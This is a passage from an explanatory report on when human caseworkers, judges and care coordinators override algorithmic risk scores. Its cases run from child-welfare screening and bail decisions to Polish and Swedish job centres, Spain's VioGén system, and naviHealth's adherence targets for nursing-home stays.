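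A comparison with earlier decisions covers the whole range of scores, but other changes, such as a new manager or a budget cut in the month the tool arrives, can distort it. Hiding the score from randomly chosen staff avoids this problem, though agencies rarely agree to it once they have paid for a tool. Faulty scores can also help separate the tool's effect from other causes, because they change the recommendation without changing the family or the claim. Two American child-welfare agencies have supplied evidence of these kinds.

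### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline screeners a tool that scored calls from 1 to 20. The screeners decide whether a report of abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. The tool used public records to predict whether the authorities would later remove a child from home and whether someone would report the child again. It displayed the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool also labeled the case "mandatory", but a screener could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

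During this period a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. The tool's database queries sometimes returned zero for information that the county did hold, so the calculation could leave out a parent's past contact with the agency. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly so. The fault created an experiment that no agency could ethically have run on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen.

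The study's data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. The study left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation, because screeners had no discretion over them. The county investigated about 45% of the remaining reports both before and after the tool arrived, probably because it was already investigating as many as it had staff for, but it chose different ones. Among cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share that screeners sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after.

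The tool clearly influenced screeners, but they did not always follow it. They investigated 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of the wrong labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. A label counts as wrong here if it didn't match the tool's own correct score, so a wrong label doesn't mean that the child was safe.

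The gap between 66% and 57% shows that screeners had a modest ability to spot bad labels. They still investigated more than half of the mislabelled families, compared with 45% of families overall. The label may have persuaded them, or these families may have been at fairly high risk anyway, since most wrong scores were close to the correct ones.

Screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score appeared, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. In this respect they showed little automation bias. When scores were too high, however, screeners clearly corrected for the error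 only among the highest scores.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was the main reason. Screeners knew what the caller had said and could look up the family in the county's records, which still showed the history missing from the calculation. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed, and people hired later might not have the same skill. The tool gave no explanation for its scores. A list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, but it might also have convinced screeners that they didn't need to open the records. The researchers could not test any of these explanations, because the county had not varied the conditions.

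### What child-welfare teams in Colorado said about their scores

The Allegheny records contain the screeners' decisions but not their conversations. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines both decisions and transcripts of conversations from Douglas County, Colorado, where small teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The county randomly assigned teams to see a risk score or to work without one, and allowed the researchers to film the meetings. The researchers obtained usable recordings of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports. The recordings date from soon after the county introduced the tool, before the pandemic moved the meetings online.

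The tool used up to 460 facts from past child-welfare and benefit records to predict whether a child would be living away from home within two years. A score of 20 meant a 35% chance, and any score below 9 meant less than 5%. Teams with access to the score were told to discuss the report and form a view before opening the score and taking it into account. They spent about 12 minutes on an average report.

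Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but had little use for those in the middle. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." Teams had to decide whether to investigate, and a 12 didn't clearly favor either choice. The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal for each score, so a team could have decided, for example, to investigate any child with a risk above 10%. But in the transcripts, caseworkers discussed only the score.

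The teams accepted scores that matched their view, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. When the score did not match, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool and kept their decision. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed that the score would be 8, learned that it was 15, and said she would stick with 8.

Caseworkers explained these disagreements in three ways. First, they thought the tool gave too much weight to the past. For example, one team declined to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the earlier concerns. Second, they suspected that the tool gave too much weight to particular facts. One team attributed a high score to alcohol, although the report said the parents had been sober for two weeks. Third, they pointed to circumstances the tool couldn't take into account. In four cases,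 for instance, they saw no need for an investigation because the family was already working with social workers or had a referral to a substance-abuse counsellor.

Some of these explanations were sound. The tool did not use the new report, so its score could not reflect a fresh injury. Others were guesses by people who had received three hours of training and little technical detail. For example, caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records. Even when a criticism was correct, the team's decision was not necessarily better than the tool's advice. A long family history may be a poor reason to investigate a minor complaint and still be a good predictor that a child will later leave home.

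Only two decisions changed because of a score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered cuts that nobody could fully explain. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert the colleagues who were already handling an earlier report about the same child. Both changes were towards more intervention. In the larger trial, teams with scores were also slightly more likely to investigate high-risk families.

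Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between scores and decisions across the reports, but that result is weaker evidence than the transcripts. The estimate was so imprecise that a score 10 points higher was consistent with anything from a fall of about 60% in the odds of an investigation to a rise of about 80%. A link would also not have proved deference, because teams could have noticed the dangers reflected in the score without ever seeing it. In the transcripts, teams stated their view before they opened the score, so a reader can see whether they changed their minds. The transcripts' main weakness is that the teams knew researchers were watching and might have followed the instructions more carefully than usual.

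### Recorded override rates in Poland and Spain

Counsellors in Polish job centres overrode their tool far less often. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to 24 questions. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and roughly a third of people received the third profile, which in practice offered most of them nothing. Counsellors could change the profile that the program proposed. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites Ministry of Labour figures from 2015 showing that they changed 0.58% of profiles.

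By the same figures, 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, so a rate of 0.58% means one or two changes per caseload. Many counsellors evidently knew how to override the program and were willing to do so occasionally.

An agreement rate above 99% overstates the program's influence, because counsellors supplied most of its data. The software took 8 of the 24 answers from existing records. For the other 16, a counsellor interviewed the unemployed person and matched their replies to a list of options that the person could not see. One question asked what made it hard to find work, and its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record.

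Counsellors dealt with such gaps in different ways. One told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she chose "too much competition" if she thought employers were rejecting a homeless person for having no address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if the problem was hygiene. Others asked more questions until they found a difficulty that was on the list. Some made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever score the program produced. A counsellor who picks answers to get a particular profile will appear in the log as agreeing with the program, although she has decided the result herself. She uses her discretion when entering the data instead of when making the final decision, and the unemployed person can't see or challenge it there.

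The program has since ended. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which personal data the program could use. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account by a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, reports that the government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

Spanish police still use the VioGén system to protect women from violent partners and former partners. Officers ask the woman questions and enter her answers, and the software returns a risk level from "no risk" to "extreme". Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, reports in its external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, that officers keep the automatic result in 95% of cases. That figure is much older than the audit, and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* traces it to a 2014 study.

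Officers departed from the software's score in 5% of cases, raising it because they thought a woman was in more danger than the software had calculated. This figure doesn't measure how often officers thought a score was too high, or how many dangerous cases they missed. If the software underestimated the risk in 5% of cases, officers might have corrected every score that was too low, like the caseworkers in Ashby. If it underestimated the risk in 20%, they corrected at most a quarter of those scores. According to a summary in the AI Incident Database, Eticas also found that officers raised scores less often when they felt overworked, but Eticas's sample was not representative.

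The 95% figure describes how officers used an early version of the police protocol and may no longer hold, because the Interior Ministry has revised the protocol three times since the 2014 study. In January 2025 the government announced an overhaul after facing questions about how well the system worked (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The new version, VioGén-2, took effect on 30 June 2025 under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). By the time of that order, police had carried out more than 7.1 million risk assessments, covering over 831,500 women. The region of Extremadura signed an agreement to join in January 2026 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y la Comunidad Autónoma*, 2026).

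Even an up-to-date override rate would be hard to interpret for a tool that predicts violence. If police protect a woman because of a high score and no attack follows, the score may have been wrong, or the protection may have worked. Catalonia's prisons have the same problem with RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend or behave dangerously in other ways. A prisoner kept inside because of a high score cannot prove it wrong by living peacefully outside. Staff can observe what happens to prisoners they release despite a high score, but they presumably choose those prisoners because they seem safer than the rest. RisCanvi remains in use. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) reports that an external audit, commissioned by the Catalan government and published in early 2024, led to proposals to add AI methods to the tool.

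### Why some offices ignore scores and others almost never depart

The form of the recommendation probably accounts for part of the difference, because overriding a category takes more effort than ignoring a score that has no consequences of its own. In Douglas County, a score of 12 had no effect on the family until the team decided what to do. The Polish program proposed a category that took effect unless the counsellor replaced it with another. VioGén is closer to the Polish system because each risk level comes with its own package of police protection.

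The Colorado teams also agreed on a view aloud, in front of colleagues, before they saw the score. Following a score that contradicted it would have meant taking back what they had just agreed. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, most unsure participants deferred to an assistant even after deciding first, but that assistant gave reasons for its advice. The Colorado score was only a number, and caseworkers could easily think of reasons against it.

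How often caseworkers override a tool also depends on how much information they have that it doesn't use. The American caseworkers had the new report, which their tools did not use, and could often name a fact that the score did not reflect. Polish counsellors had less extra information. Their interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and they entered much of what they learned into the questionnaire. A counsellor who disagreed with how the program might treat an answer could choose a different answer before the program calculated the profile, and would then have no reason to override the profile.

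Polish counsellors also faced more obstacles to departing from the tool's advice. They had to justify each change in writing, and the software displayed a warning that it kept a record. AlgorithmWatch reports that they mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Douglas County, by contrast, told its teams that no score required a particular decision. Allegheny County falls between the two. Its screeners needed approval to depart from a mandatory label, but they still did so in about a third of cases.

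These offices differ in so many ways that comparing them can't establish how much each difference matters. The Polish job centres are easier to compare with one another, because they all worked under the same law and used the same program. AlgorithmWatch found that in many places the computer's result was effectively the final decision, while in others it was only one part of a wider assessment. Some staff adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted. AlgorithmWatch attributes much of this variation to the culture of the local office.

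## When departing from the model improves the decision

Caseworkers in the invented offices of Ashby and Barton overrode their tools equally often, but only Ashby's overrides improved the decisions. Overriding the model helps when the caseworker knows something relevant that the model lacks and overrides it only where that knowledge matters. Ruth Amis phoned Peter Hale and learned about his back pay, which the model had no record of. If she then overrode every flag on a claimant whose income had risen, she would restore payments to people who really were overpaid.

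### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a tool recommends paying or stopping each of 1,000 claims and is wrong about 200 of them. A caseworker overrides 100 of the recommendations. Because there are only two possible actions, each override either corrects an error or creates one. If 70 overrides correct errors and 30 create them, the number of errors falls to 200 − 70 + 30 = 160. If 45 correct errors and 55 create them, it rises to 200 − 45 + 55 = 210.

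A caseworker's overrides improve decisions only if more than half of them are right. If she overrode the tool in 100 files picked at random, she would correct about 20 errors. If she chooses the 100 files herself and corrects 45 errors, she is more than twice as good as chance at spotting the tool's mistakes, but she still makes the decisions worse overall because the other 55 overrides are wrong. Getting more than half right is harder with a better tool because there are fewer errors to find.

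Some of her overrides may also be well worth making, despite her average. Suppose 20 of the 100 rest on a document, such as a letter from an employer, and 18 of these are right. The other 80 rest on her general impression of the claimant, and 27 of these are right, which gives the same total of 45. If she had made only the 20 documented overrides, total errors would have fallen to 184.

Counting errors in this way treats them all as equally harmful. If wrongly stopping a benefit is three times as harmful as wrongly paying one, overrides that restore payments reduce harm when more than a quarter of them are correct. Overrides that stop payments have to be correct more than three-quarters of the time. Suppose all 100 overrides changed "stop" to "pay". The 45 correct ones would prevent 135 units of harm, three each, and the 55 mistaken ones would cause 55 units. Errors would rise from 200 to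 210, but harm would fall by 80 units.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

This arithmetic requires knowing which overrides were right, but the decision itself often prevents anyone from finding out, as it does when Catalan prisoners are kept inside because of a high score. Likewise, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court or been arrested again. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

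Researchers can't work out how detained defendants would have behaved if released by looking only at the people whom judges did release, because judges don't choose those people at random. They can make progress if the court assigns defendants to judges more or less by chance. Each judge then sees a similar mix of people, so researchers can use the lenient judges' records to see what happens when the kind of defendant whom stricter judges detain is released.

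Suppose one judge releases 80% of her defendants, and 12% of those released miss court or get arrested. Another releases 90%, and 13% of those released do. Extending a straight line through these two points to a judge who releases everyone suggests that about 14% of all defendants would miss court or get arrested. The estimate assumes the trend stays linear, which is safer if some judges already release nearly everyone.

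The same method can show how an algorithm would have performed alone. If the algorithm would release everyone with a score of 4 or less and no one else, researchers repeat the calculation for just those defendants.

### Bail judges and their algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this method on 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city in the US. The 62 judges in the study handled these cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, and it recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

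A judge may override an algorithm because she weighs the harms of detention and release differently from its designers and wants to release more people. This doesn't mean she is bad at predicting. To separate her preference from her predictive skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 85% of her defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. Because the release rates were the same, any difference in outcomes came from whom she chose to release.

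About 90% of judges made worse release decisions than the algorithm. On average, the rate of misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that the rate among those they detained would have been only about 9%. That estimate has a wide margin of error, but it suggests that many of the detained defendants were less risky than those released.

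The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. The better judges were no more experienced than the rest and overrode the algorithm about as often. Both groups overrode it for defendants who looked much the same on the facts it used. The better judges probably differed in their use of other facts. The judges decided from a written report that included details the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave far more weight to demographic facts such as race.

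The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which another released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk people, which did not measurably improve results. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group. The better judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so accuracy and fairness did not conflict here.

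Luck explains only part of these differences. A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases averaged about 0.7 points worse than it in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the top 10% reliably, so a court that wanted to leave overrides to its best judges would have trouble choosing them.

The finding depends on the extrapolation. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every detained defendant. A more cautious version, which extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the extremes beyond that, still put the share at 87% or more.

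These judges also had little chance to learn anything new. They generally decided before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Amis could ask Hale a question and check the answer, so the 90% figure may not apply to caseworkers who gather their own evidence.

### Greatest need and greatest benefit

Swedish employment caseworkers do talk to the people they decide about. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) applied the same method to 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made about people who became unemployed in 2022. The Swedish Public Employment Service used a tool that predicted from 26 facts whether a jobseeker would find work within six months without help. The tool recommended either searching alone or joining a programme, such as coaching or vocational training. Jobseekers booked a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker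 they would get, so the pairing was close to random.

Caseworkers saw only the recommended category, but Rambjer had the underlying scores and the agency's cutoffs, which changed with how long someone had been unemployed, so she could rank jobseekers as the tool did. For each caseworker, she worked out which jobseekers the tool would have left to search alone if it had left the same share as the caseworker did.

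Even a perfect prediction would not determine who should get a place on a programme. Suppose a course has one place left. Anna has a 20% chance of finding work without it and a 25% chance with it, while Johan's chance would rise from 50% to 70%. Anna needs help more, but the course would raise Johan's chance by 20 points and hers by only 5. The tool would prioritise Anna because it predicts only what happens without help. The agency wants both to help people at risk of long unemployment and to raise overall employment, so a caseworker who could recognise people like Johan might improve on the tool.

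On average, Swedish caseworkers did worse than the tool by both standards. To measure need, Rambjer looked at the people whom caseworkers left to search alone. If caseworkers had reserved programmes for those who needed them most, the others should have found work easily. The share of these others who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the tool. Only 20% of caseworkers beat the tool on this measure, though 71% did better than chance.

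To measure the benefit of departing from the tool, she compared jobseekers who happened to meet a caseworker who often departed from it with those whose caseworker seldom did. Compared with never departing, the average departure rate of 13.5% was associated with full-time employment 1.4 percentage points lower after six months. By twelve months there was no clear difference in employment.

Part of the early fall occurred because caseworkers put more people in programmes than the tool would have (about 13% rather than 9%), and people on a course have less time to look for work. But Rambjer attributes most of the fall to which people the caseworkers chose. She thinks they may have tried to pick people who would benefit but failed to identify them. She could follow people for only about a year, and some training may take longer to help.

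The reasons caseworkers gave are more encouraging. When the tool recommended job-search assistance and a caseworker let the person search alone, she had to record why. The table shows the share of these people who found full-time work within six months, alongside Rambjer's estimate of 55.6% for jobseekers in general.

| Caseworker's reason | Share finding work, compared with jobseekers in general |
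|---|---|
| **Already working or about to start a job** | 23.5 points higher |
| **Good chance of finding work** | 6.8 points higher |
| **Already getting help from a body funded by employers and unions** | 16.5 points lower |
| **On the board of a company** | 17.5 points lower |
| **Declined the programme** | 32.0 points lower |

A definite fact, such as a job starting next month, was a much better reason to depart from the model than a caseworker's general estimate, though that estimate also seems to have been better than chance. The last three reasons came from the agency's guidelines, not from predictions. The guidelines excluded company board members and people who already had other help, and told caseworkers to take jobseekers' wishes into account. A test that counts only jobs will score these departures as mistakes.

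The tool was weak, partly because it relied heavily on facts about a person's postcode area. It classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random guessing. The agency replaced it in April 2023 with a version that classified about 75% correctly, and Rambjer's results do not cover departures from the new version.

### Predictions that leave out the new report

In child protection, the model's prediction is further from the question the worker has to answer. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western US where small teams screen reports of abuse or neglect, as they do in Douglas County. Like Douglas County's tool, the western county's tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, and it did not use the new report. Vaithianathan also helped to develop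 Allegheny County's tool.

The score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. But a team has to decide whether a child is in imminent danger of serious harm. If a team rightly investigates a fresh injury despite a low score, and the child is not later removed from home, that decision counts as an error in a test of who predicts removals better. Haim and Vaithianathan agree that teams should use their discretion when a report contains something new and important. Otherwise, they think teams would do better to follow the score.

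Removal is also an awkward measure of danger because the agency itself decides which children to remove. If the team turns down a report about a child, that child is less likely to come to the agency's attention, and so less likely to be removed, however much danger the child is in.

The county's software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, and Haim and Vaithianathan used this difference to estimate the tool's effect. They conclude that access to the score led teams to investigate somewhat fewer low-risk reports and to handle more of the rest through a less intrusive process. The effects were small and faded with time. The evidence is weak because the records did not reliably separate morning from afternoon meetings before the tool arrived. After that, morning teams accepted 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, but some or all of that gap may have existed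 already.

Injuries that hospitals record are a better measure, since a hospital treats a child whether or not the agency has investigated. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another child-protection agency, in which injury-related hospital stays were 29% lower among children whose teams could see a risk score. The teams investigated as many families as before and could ignore the score. This is good evidence that workers with a tool can do better than workers without one. The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so it can't show whether the teams' departures from the score helped.

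### Departures and racial disparities

When workers depart from the model, they can change who bears the burden of investigations as well as how many mistakes the agency makes. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues studied this among Allegheny County's hotline screeners. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with better data that the county later sent the researchers. The table shows the corrected shares of children the county investigated between 2016 and 2018, and the shares it would have investigated by following the tool.

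| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool alone** | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| **Screeners with the tool** | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The comparison is not quite even, because "tool alone" means investigating every child in the high-risk category, which is more children than the screeners chose. A stricter rule of investigating only children with the "mandatory" label would have covered about 26% of children, far fewer than the screeners investigated, and the gap would still have been 11.7 points. Investigating fewer families therefore doesn't fully explain the screeners' smaller gap.

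Most screeners had not set out to reduce racial disparities, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a post from the research lab where some of the team worked. The screeners described the reduction as a side effect of reading each case in context. One screener checked a parent's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and thought a prison term from ten years earlier had no bearing on the present.

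It is unclear whether the screeners were also more accurate. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the screeners for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They also object to judging screeners by the outcomes the tool predicts, comparing this to scoring a player in "a game they are not actually playing".

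Later work suggests that tools can reduce disparities too. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a 2023 study that found racial gaps in Allegheny's decisions narrowed after the county introduced its tool. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, access to the score reduced the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children, perhaps because teams that saw a low score compared a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. These results are consistent with those of Stapleton and colleagues in Allegheny, because the later studies compare workers who have a tool with workers who don't, while Stapleton and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone.

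Narrowing a gap between groups can leave some people worse off. The Swedish tool recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, a larger difference than Rambjer thought their job prospects justified. Caseworkers brought the figures to 15.3% and 12.7%, mostly by sending more natives to programmes. Natives whose caseworker often departed from the tool's recommendations were less likely to be in full-time work later, while immigrants' employment was unaffected.

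### Noise, or things the model can't count

People who want to restrict discretion also have evidence from beyond judges and job centres. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, all from before the current generation of AI models. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The Los Angeles caseworkers who had the most accurate chatbots fit this pattern.

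People and the AI system together tended to be more accurate than either alone only where people were already more accurate than the system. This may be because people who know a subject well can also tell when the advice is bad, while people who are less accurate than the system have to guess, which adds random errors.

Managers at Peru's environmental enforcement agency seem to have had knowledge that was missing from their algorithm. The field experiment in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) randomly assigned analysts lists of cases drawn up by either a manager or an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. The experiment measured speed, not whether the agency reached the right decisions, but it shows that replacing human discretion can worsen an agency's performance.

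Defenders of discretion argue that studies of overrides measure too little of what matters in a decision. This is persuasive for child protection, where the tools ignore the new report, and for Swedish job centres, where caseworkers also had to apply eligibility rules. It is much less persuasive for bail, where the judges studied could legally consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues found much the same result when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crimes. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

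A better argument for letting people override the model, in both bail and benefits cases, is that an average over ordinary months leaves out rare breakdowns. A caseworker who corrects 45 errors a month and creates 55 adds 10 errors a month, or 240 over two years. Letting her override the model would still be worthwhile if a data fault produced hundreds of wrong recommendations once in those two years and she caught more than 240 of them. But when Allegheny County had such a fault, its screeners still investigated more than half of the mislabelled families, so an agency can't assume that the people it keeps in place for emergencies will notice one.

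## When staff are scored on agreement with the model

An adherence target is a performance measure that scores staff on how closely their decisions match the tool's recommendations. It gives a caseworker a reason to agree with the tool that has nothing to do with the case. If she were thinking only of the claimant, she should override the tool when the likely good outweighs the likely harm. With an adherence target, she may also consider how an override will affect her annual review and her supervisor's opinion of her.

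### What a penalty does to a worthwhile override

Suppose Ruth Amis thinks the tool is wrong about a claim with probability *q*. Correcting an error is worth *B*, and a mistaken departure costs *C*. Departing also costs her *K* at work, in the same units, whether or not she turns out to be right. *K* could be a smaller bonus, an unpleasant meeting or a slightly higher chance of losing her job. Departing is worthwhile to her only if

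*q* × *B* − (1 − *q*) × *C* − *K* > 0

which means that

*q* > (*C* + *K*) / (*B* + *C*)

Let *B* be 10 and *C* be 5. With no penalty, Amis departs whenever she thinks the tool has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. A penalty of 5 raises the threshold to two in three. A penalty of 10 raises it to certainty, so she gains nothing by departing even if she has proof that the tool is wrong.

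A small penalty mainly discourages doubtful overrides. Suppose 10 of Amis's 14 overrides last month were based on documents, with *q* at 0.9, and the other four on hunches, with *q* at 0.5. Each documented override was then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 on average, and each hunch 2.5, for a total of 95. A penalty of 5 would have stopped only the four hunches, losing 10 of that total, while a penalty of 10 would have stopped all 14 overrides and lost the full 95.

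The penalty also affects whether Amis looks for evidence. She phoned Peter Hale because his answer could change her decision. If the penalty meant she would follow the tool whatever he said, the call would only use up time. Her agreement rate would rise, and she would no longer know which of the tool's recommendations were wrong.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom describe the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), a classic economics paper on incentives. Most jobs combine several tasks that compete for the same time and attention, and an employer can usually measure some better than others. If she rewards the tasks she can measure, workers neglect the rest. One of their examples is paying teachers by test scores, which may lead them to neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom show that an employer can sometimes do better by paying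 a flat wage, even when she can measure one task well, provided that workers take some care without a bonus.

Offices record whether caseworkers agree with the model but seldom learn which decisions were correct. An agency that wants accurate decisions but scores staff on agreement is therefore rewarding what it can measure instead of what it wants, as a school does when it pays teachers for test results.

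### naviHealth and its predicted discharge dates

The best-documented adherence target comes from American health insurance. Medicare, the federal programme for people aged 65 and over, can pay for up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay if the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation. Most people eligible for Medicare now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which the government pays a private insurer a set amount per member to provide at least the same basic benefits.

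The insurer saves money when a member leaves the facility sooner. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) puts the average cost of a stay under traditional Medicare at about $14,650 in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. Some of the savings are legitimate. Facilities used to keep patients longer than necessary because Medicare would pay, and most people would rather recover at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection.

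The company naviHealth manages these stays for UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, and for competitors such as Humana. UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. In a series for the health news outlet STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff to describe how naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict.

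A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and abilities, such as how much help they need to eat with a spoon or reach the toilet. The tool finds similar patients in a database of 6 million and estimates how long the patient will stay, how much therapy they will need and what help they will need afterwards. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

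The estimate is an average of what happened to other people. Medicare has to determine whether this man still needs daily skilled care, and on day 17 he might, even if the tool predicts well overall. The length of past stays also depended on things other than health. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that people leave nursing homes because they cannot pay or have poor insurance, and that the algorithm learns from those departures too.

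UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and the sworn statements filed with it state that a care coordinator may approve more days but may not deny them. If she cannot establish that the patient still needs the care, she refers the case to a medical director, a physician who reviews it individually and decides under Medicare's criteria. About 1,500 coordinators handle continuing stays, and naviHealth has the equivalent of about 122 full-time medical directors. nH Predict helps set the date of each review, although the company says the coordinator is responsible for the schedule and uses her clinical judgement.

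A coordinator therefore departs from the tool whenever she keeps a patient covered past the date it predicts. Formally, she needs no one's permission.

### A target of 3%, then 1%

Internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman show that in 2022 naviHealth told its coordinators to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm had projected. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. One document lists this target among a case manager's goals for the year, under the instruction to "ensure appropriate utilization". A presentation to a larger group of staff tracked coordinators' monthly performance against the 1% target. They met it early in 2023 but went over 1% in the summer.

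According to other documents, coordinators were to raise the date with the patient and the facility on the first visit, and again 24 to 48 hours before a denial. If a nurse objected that the patient was not safe to leave, the training material suggested replying that the projection came from similar patients around the country and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" A naviHealth spokesperson said the aim was to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question could do that, but it also makes the prediction the default and leaves the nurse to disprove it.

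The consequences for coordinators who missed the target are less certain, because the evidence comes mainly from former employees. Several told Ross and Herman that managers had given them less freedom after the 2020 takeover. Those who repeatedly tried to extend stays faced questions about whether they needed retraining, and three former case managers said that missing the target could get them disciplined or fired. One said the algorithm had gone from a way to anticipate the length of a stay to "a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences."

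Only one of those three, Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia, let the reporters use her name. She said that naviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. The company had first placed her on a performance plan. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Her account supports the claim that missing the target counted against staff, but it can't show that she would have kept her job by meeting it.

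Lynch also described a man recovering from knee surgery who could not yet climb the stairs at home when his predicted date arrived. Lynch's manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. The director of rehabilitation replied that the man was 78 and they would not do that. Lynch thought Medicare's rules probably did not support a longer stay, so the story is poor evidence of a wrongful denial, but it does show a manager responding to an obstacle by looking for a way to keep the date.

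Coordinators were also held accountable for appeals. A patient who appealed usually gained several days, and in 2023 a supervisor showed staff that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to stays. Lynch recalled being told that her own appeal numbers were too high. In the formula, this accountability adds to *K*. A coordinator who recommended ending a stay against her better judgement could still get into trouble if the patient won an appeal with the argument she had left out.

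### How the target adds up

naviHealth applied the target to the total number of days across a coordinator's patients. If the algorithm allotted 100 days to ten patients, they could use no more than 101 between them.

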